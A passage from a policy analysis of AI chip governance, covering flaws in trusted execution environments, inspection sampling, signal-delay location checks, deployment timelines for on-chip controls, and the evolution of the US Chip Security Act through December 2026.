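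| 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with an older type of memory | Yes |
| October 2025 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on current servers | Yes |
| April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP: an administrator could compromise a protected virtual machine | No |
| August 2026 | AMD's security processor: unauthorised code could run | Yes |

Six of the nine entries required no physical access. This is a problem for limits set in firmware, because a chip's owner controls the software around it from the first day.

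All nine concern the server's processors, not its accelerators. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites several studies of flaws in Nvidia's GPUs, but these typically assume that attacker and victim share the GPU, a situation that concerns cloud customers more than regulators. The record is therefore only indirect evidence about an accelerator's own root of trust.

### What the 2025 findings did to GPU attestation

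In October 2025, academics showed that someone with physical access to a server's memory could obtain the keys that current Intel and AMD processors use to sign their attestation reports, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

This affected Nvidia's chips too, although the weakness was in the server's main processor. As Asad and Grunseid explain, a customer using Nvidia's confidential mode checks two reports, one from the processor about the virtual machine and one from the GPU about itself. Once someone else has the processor's signing keys, the customer can no longer trust the processor's report. The researchers said an attacker could then run AI workloads without any TEE protection.

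This means that a customer's data may leak and that a correctly signed report to a regulator may be false. If two governments tested each other's models, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, they could no longer rely on attestation to prove which code was running. An operating licence or a Fixed Set is less exposed, because the accelerator can do the checking itself, without the processor's keys.

Intel and AMD do not regard any of this as a defect. AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). It had given the same answer to another finding that year (AMD, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*). Intel also says the October work does not change its position (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). In a longer note, Intel (2025) adds that its memory encryption offers only limited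 confidentiality against physical attackers and does not protect the data's integrity, as it had stated in 2021.

The security expert Bruce Schneier objects in his Schneier on Security post *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Some of the makers' documents exclude physical access. But SecurityWeek describes these products as protecting data even from malicious insiders, and a customer could easily take that to include insiders with physical access to the hardware.

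Intel advises anyone relying on a TEE to find out how the machine is physically protected. This is sensible advice for a bank renting from a large cloud company, but it doesn't help a regulator who suspects the machine's owner. Chipmakers can revisit their decision to exclude physical attacks from their threat models. AMD released updates for the flaw described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), even though the flaw requires physical access and falls outside the company's threat model.

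### One chip or all of them

A successful attack may affect one chip or every chip of the same design, depending on what the attacker obtains.

| What the attacker obtains | Chips affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's private key | One, if the regulator knows which chip the key belongs to | Stop accepting the key |
| The licence issuer's signing key | All chips that accept its licences | A new key, if the chips can accept one |
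| A flaw in shared firmware | All chips that run that version | An update that owners cannot refuse |
| A flaw in the circuits | All chips of that design | New chips |

The condition in the first row matters because, if a regulator accepts a report signed by any genuine processor, someone with one stolen key can sign reports for machines that have no working protection. A register of which key belongs to which machine limits the damage. Intel notes that platform owners can already identify their machines by certificate during attestation.

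Petrie's off-switch design does badly in the second row because its public key is part of the circuit, so nobody could replace it if the matching private key were stolen.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes a flaw in shared firmware. A single missing check led AMD to issue updates for four lines of server processors, and later for its embedded processors. The bulletin lists the version that a processor's attestation report should show after the update, so a remote party can refuse reports from machines without it. This solves the problem for a cloud customer, but enforcing a limit on a processor's owner would also require the forced updates that CNAS proposes.

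### Three tiers of attacker

The difference between one chip and all of them is central to Ansari's division of attackers into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and states.

Ansari expects firms to look mainly for logical weaknesses, such as a mistake in how a chip checks its licence or a workload that a classifier fails to recognise. Signed firmware and secure boot can address many of these weaknesses.

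Non-state groups in permissive countries could also attack selected chips physically, with tools anyone can buy. Ansari doubts that Petrie's small security blocks would withstand such attacks, because 40,000 transistors per block looks barely enough to include the defences that smart cards and payment terminals need. An enclosure has more room for defences because it can concentrate them in one place.

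A state has specialised laboratories that can alter or reverse-engineer a chip, but doing this to thousands of chips would cost too much even for a state. Ansari therefore worries more about the supply chain, where someone could affect a whole production run by inserting a back door during design, manufacture or packaging.

The argument about cost depends on how long it takes to unlock each chip, which Ansari does not estimate. Suppose a state has 100 laboratory teams and wants to unlock 10,000 chips. At two days per chip, the teams would finish in 200 days, and a government that had spent $400 million on the chips might well pay for that. At a month per chip, they would need more than eight years, and the chips would be obsolete by then. Tamper resistance that only slows a laboratory down can therefore be very valuable, as long as the chips don't share a flaw that lets the attacker unlock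 them without laboratory work.

Ansari therefore asks only for evidence of an attack, not for protection that no state could defeat. Someone could find that evidence later by examining chips, cutting some open, or comparing them with a register. This approach follows that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and checks them with visits, remote surveillance and environmental samples.

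This approach is attractive because a seal that a state cannot convincingly replace is far easier to make than a chip that a state cannot open. Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable now. However, the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits with destructive tests and continuous monitoring, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", according to a framework Ansari cites.

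### How many chips to check

Inspectors can check a sample of chips for tampering instead of examining every one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a similar approach to monitoring large training runs. As Ansari describes it, firmware would periodically save a record of the model in training, and inspectors would analyse the records from a sample of chips.

Suppose that an owner has altered a share *p* of its chips. A chip chosen at random is unaltered with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such chips are all unaltered with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of finding at least one altered chip is therefore

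1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1 percent of the chips are altered, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent.

| Share of chips altered | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If a small share *p* of the chips has been tampered with, about 3/*p* random checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The total number of chips hardly matters. For a share of 1 percent, about 300 checks are enough in a cluster of 10,000 chips or 100,000.

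But a regulator probably cares about the number of altered chips rather than their share. A thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, nearly a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A thousand altered chips are 1 percent of a stock of 100,000 but only 0.1 percent of a million, so a country with ten times as many chips needs ten times as many checks to rule out the same secret training run.

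The formula also assumes that the inspectors choose each chip at random from a complete list. A chip missing from the list cannot be selected, however many checks they make. Opening four racks of 72 accelerators is much quicker than visiting 288 places around a data centre, but it can cut the chance of finding an alteration from about 95 percent to 4 percent. If the owner altered whole racks at a time, four racks amount to only four checks.

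Inspectors must also arrive before the owner can move anything. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the American bill mentions "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the point about notice is sound, because an owner who knows the date can swap altered chips for clean ones.

The least certain assumption is that inspectors recognise tampering when they see it. If they recognise it with probability *q*, the formula becomes

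1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*.

With *q* at one half and 1 percent of chips altered, 300 checks give only a 78 percent chance of detecting an altered chip, and getting back to 95 percent takes about 600. If the tampering leaves no visible trace, *q* is zero and extra checks don't help. A back door inserted at the factory poses this problem. Every chip has it, so one check would be enough if anyone knew what to look for.

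Inspectors could also make false accusations. If they wrongly suspect one clean chip in a thousand, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one. Under a treaty, the two sides would need an agreed way to settle these cases, probably by opening the suspect chip in front of both. Opening a chip destroys it, but even destroying all 300 would cost only $12 million at the earlier assumed price of $40,000 each, or 0.3 percent of the value of a cluster of 100,000 chips.

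Inspectors can avoid some of this by monitoring the site instead of examining the chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, describes a system that could use existing AI chips. Guards, access controls and inspections would ensure that the equipment is correctly installed and wired, without anyone having to examine the inside of a chip. Seals and hardware keys could still help, but they would not be the only defence against counterfeits and tampering. The system would require a permanent presence at the site, which few owners would accept without a treaty.

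### When inspectors cannot enter

Tamper evidence depends on inspections, as CNAS recognises, and the nuclear comparison shows that a state can end them. Ansari notes that the IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects and cannot disable a facility remotely. North Korea expelled its inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Other governments had almost four years' warning but failed to use it. A large training run can finish in three months, so a state that expelled AI inspectors might have its model before other governments had agreed on a response.

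A treaty could make licence renewal depend on inspections, so that the chips of a state that refused them would soon stop working. This works only if the state's laboratories cannot remove the licence check, but tamper evidence was supposed to make such strong tamper resistance unnecessary. The two approaches are easier to combine if the chip has to resist tampering only for a limited time. In the example above, 100 teams that each needed a month per chip could unlock about 300 chips in the 90 days after inspectors were expelled, too few for a leading model.

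Inspections do even less about smuggled chips, because the inspectors do not know where to go.

### Checking location by signal delay

Location checks are meant to help with smuggled chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is very uncertain because researchers have to infer it from detected smuggling.

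In the signal-delay check described earlier, the chip can be no further from the server than

speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It is usually much closer, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre, cables take detours, and equipment along the way adds delay. These delays can only make the chip seem further away than it is, so a quick reply can prove that the chip is outside a restricted country, but a slow one proves very little.

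For this reason the servers have to be fairly close to the chips. If the nearest restricted territory is 2,000 kilometres from the server, a reply within 13 milliseconds shows that the chip is outside that territory. But a reply from a permitted chip 1,400 kilometres away would take 14 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable, so that chip would fail the test.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found the method feasible in the near future with software alone. It is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. According to Ansari, the paper estimates that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

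The most thorough comparison so far comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote its 2026 report, told Tavenner that the team had examined physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. The team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria.

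The team then modelled the cost of signal-delay checks and physical inspections, and how many diverted chips each would detect, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the signal-delay checks. This result depends on how often the checks work against real smugglers, which nobody has yet measured. CSET recommends signal-delay checks supported by a few physical inspections. The inspections are most useful as a follow-up when a chip has given a suspicious reply or none.

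Feldgoise acknowledges that delay checks have serious limitations. One is that they identify a chip by a key stored inside it. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access may be able to extract that key, and the reply then no longer proves where the chip is. They propose recognising each GPU by small variations in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

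A location check also cannot show whether somebody has altered the chip or who is using it. A chip in an approved data centre passes even if a Chinese company rents it over the internet. A failed check is only a lead. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security has to pursue it, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

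## Development time, chips already sold and the law

A location check can run on software alone, so it could be in use within months. Limits built into a chip's circuits would take years to reach the market, and by then buyers would own many chips without them. American lawmakers have so far concentrated on location checks.

### What the published schedules measure

Estimates of how long it would take to put controls on AI chips range from one to eight years, mostly because they cover different work. Some cover only the time until a design is ready, while others include the time until older chips no longer matter. The last column shows when each period would end if engineers started in January 2027.

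| Estimate | What it covers | Time | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's firmware licence | First deployment on an existing chip design | Up to 1 year | By January 2028 |
| CNAS's on-chip controls | Development only | 18 months to 4 years | Mid-2028 to January 2031 |
| The same, plus the 4 years Ansari cites | Development, then wide deployment | 5.5 to 8 years | Mid-2032 to January 2035 |
| flexHEG attached to an accelerator | Development and straightforward integration | 2 to 4 years | January 2029 to January 2031 |
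| flexHEG built into an accelerator | Redesign, then the remaining useful life of older chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Late 2030 to late 2034 |

Petrie's estimate is the shortest because a firmware update needs no new silicon. New circuits must be designed, tested and manufactured, and a mistake in the finished chip can mean repeating much of that work. But firmware can only use the hardware already on the chip, so an update cannot add one-time fuses, a tamper-detecting mesh or an Interlock on the data path.

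A firmware update reaches chips that have already been sold only if their owners install it. A law-abiding cloud company probably would, but a smuggler would not. The forced updates CNAS describes don't solve this, because they work only on chips that left the factory with a rule to stop working when their firmware is out of date. So a firmware control would mostly cover chips sold after it was introduced, as a control built into new silicon would, but it could start several years earlier.

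The estimates that include deployment are more similar than they appear. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for redesigning an accelerator, which leaves 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to lose their value in frontier development, close to Ansari's four years. In both estimates, replacing the old chips takes about as long as designing the new ones, or longer.

Each of these periods starts only when someone commits to the work. CNAS published its estimate in January 2024. By its most optimistic figure, a manufacturer that started then could have finished by mid-2025. No manufacturer appears to have announced such a chip.

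### How fast controlled chips would come to dominate

Wide deployment may take less than four years if sales keep growing as they have. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI computing, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. When sales grow steadily at this rate, the total computing power ever sold also doubles about every nine months.

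Suppose that every chip sold after a certain date has the controls and that nobody retires an old chip. After *t* months, the total is 2^(*t*/9) times what it was at the start, and only the original stock lacks controls. The controlled share of all computing power is therefore

1 − 2^(−*t*/9),

which is 60 percent after one year, 84 percent after two and 94 percent after three. The table changes one assumption at a time.

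| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| Owners retire chips after four years | 62% | 86% | 96% |
| Sales growth slows to a doubling every 18 months | 54% | 75% | 86% |
| Sales stop growing | 48% | 65% | 73% |
| Controls reach new chips gradually over two years | 17% | 54% | 82% |
| A tenth of new computing power has no controls | 54% | 76% | 84% |
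| Half of new computing power has no controls | 30% | 42% | 47% |

Retiring old chips makes little difference, because chips more than four years old would provide only about 2.5 percent of total computing power. Slower growth matters more, and Epoch's figures already show growth slowing from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since. Even if sales stopped growing on the first day, chips with controls would still account for nearly half of all computing power within a year.

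The assumption that every new chip has the controls is much weaker. Manufacturers sell several models at once and are unlikely to redesign them all at the same time. Some manufacturers, particularly Chinese ones, would also be outside the regime and have no reason to obey an American rule. If these manufacturers supplied a tenth of new computing power, the controlled share could never pass 90 percent.

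That tenth could also grow. If the outside manufacturers' output doubled every six months while everyone else's doubled every nine, the outside manufacturers would account for 31 percent of sales after three years. These growth rates are only illustrative, but a rising share is plausible because Beijing is reportedly limiting imports to protect its own chipmakers. A treaty signed by China could cover Chinese factories, which an American export rule cannot.

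A high share of chips with controls can also be misleading, because older chips without them remain in use. Smugglers took an estimated 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and none of these have such controls. Tavenner equates them to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. If they were all H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, or 140 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They are surely not all in one place, but a small share of the world's computing power is enough for some very large training runs.

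At Epoch's rate, delaying the first controlled chips by three years would make the stock of uncontrolled chips 16 times as large. That favours releasing an imperfect firmware control soon over waiting for a much better one in new silicon, unless the firmware control is so weak that owners remove it at once. A manufacturer could also do both.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main American bill on the subject, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), deals with smuggling. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. That August, Huizenga drafted the measure as an amendment to the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), but it did not become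 law.

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Prosecutors had just indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that this gave the effort new urgency. In June, Huizenga offered a further revision for the next defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

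| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification | A mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has been illegally diverted | The same |
| Deadline | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Reports of possible diversion or tampering | Required | Required | Commerce may require them |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
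| If Commerce finds further mechanisms appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

The June text offers several ways to meet the main requirement: periodic inspection, a signal-delay check, or a periodic statement from a trusted company, normally one based in the United States, that it can account for all the chips. The text calls this statement an attestation, though it comes from the company and not from the chip. Commerce could also accept other methods that give "significant confidence" and could set different rules for different regions.

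### Limits on use and tamper protection in the bill

No version of the bill would require a networking limit or a restricted operating mode. The May 2025 version came closest, because it would have ordered a study of ways to verify workloads and "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Making a smuggled chip slow down or stop would count as modifying its functionality. Commerce would have had to require whatever it found appropriate, so the study could have led to a mandate.

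By June 2026, both items were gone from the list of things to study. The June text also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device work only in certain places.) It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that involve physical changes to hardware. Commerce would keep its other powers over exports, and the clauses do not prohibit it from requiring these measures. But a manufacturer that opposed an operating licence could cite the clauses as a sign of what Congress intended.

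Both the May 2025 and June 2026 texts keep tamper protection only as a subject for study. They order Commerce to examine ways of preventing tampering, including their cost, their effect on performance and any new vulnerabilities they might create. Commerce would also have to estimate what it would cost someone to defeat these protections "at-scale". Ansari's argument about the cost of unlocking thousands of chips needs such an estimate.

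The June text is too narrow to serve as a general limit on AI chips. It covers only data-centre products and excludes chips that mainly switch network traffic, so it would not apply to a pod limit placed in a switch. It also exempts every chip in the United States. In the earlier calculation, exempting half of new computing power kept the controlled share below 50 percent indefinitely, no matter how well the rule worked abroad.

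Competition from foreign chips could weaken the rule further. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing export powers had not dealt with the problem of foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days before any waiver.

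Commerce could keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but would not have to. Rehman argues that record-keeping should be compulsory, since a treaty might later depend on the records. This is a good argument because random inspections need a complete list of chips, which would be much harder to compile years later, after several resales.

Rehman also objects to the bill's deadlines. If the June text became law in December 2026, Commerce would have to finish its first rule by December 2027 and its first study of tamper protection by December 2028. Any requirements based on that study could then take up to two more years, until December 2030. By then, at Epoch's rate, the world's stock of AI computing power would be about 40 times as large, and most of it might have no tamper protection. As Rehman notes, these are the latest dates allowed, so Commerce could move faster.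 Petrie and Aarne's estimates for new hardware suggest that manufacturers might not be ready much earlier, unless they began work before the rule required it.

### The defence bill of December 2026

By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the defence bill. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China's government had denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains. In early December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

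The final House version of the defence bill includes all three measures, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Support grew after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips being diverted to China. A year earlier, Nvidia led a successful effort to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill.

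*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the defense bill's text on December 8 and that the House could vote on it that week. The article describes the chip-security part as new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Another part would block exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The bill would also make Commerce require export licences for remote access to AI chips, which would address the cloud loophole that CSIS described. Officials would issue these licences to companies, and the chips would not check them.

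### Industry objections and the case for tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

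Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of Nvidia's position, saying company representatives had told him in technical discussions that Nvidia could implement the measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. In December 2025 the company had announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

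Foster's account is one side's memory of a private conversation, but it fits the other evidence. IAPS found that signal-delay checks were feasible with software alone, and Nvidia had acknowledged that it could send location data. The SIA has a stronger case on "untested", since nobody has measured how well the checks work against real smugglers. Its claim of "infeasible" is harder to defend, because ordinary inspections would satisfy the text. The dispute also concerns only tracking, and a company that can easily report a chip's location may still be years away from building a limit that the chip's owner cannot remove.

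Supporters mainly argue from national security. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that if America exports advanced chips, it needs "confidence that they don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) likewise urged members to support the bill as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. The May 2025 bill also included a commercial argument, that better detection could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to friendly countries. The June text calls for Commerce to recommend such changes. This resembles the exemption that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggested in 2023, except that the better treatment would depend on a way to detect diversion rather than on networking limits.

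The way companies sell chips makes smuggling hard to detect. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that factories outside the United States make most of the chips that American companies sell abroad. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can divert it at any of these stages. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but nobody knows what share of all schemes these represent. Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but he considers it impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

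The official cost estimate covers little of this. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would add the equivalent of ten full-time employees at BIS, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. That leaves few people to investigate suspicious chips, at an agency that already has very few resources. The estimate also excludes the cost of adding mechanisms to chips that need an export licence, because American budget law does not treat the conditions of such a licence as a mandate on business.

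Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and these would be verified before a chip could connect. The June text does not require operating licences.
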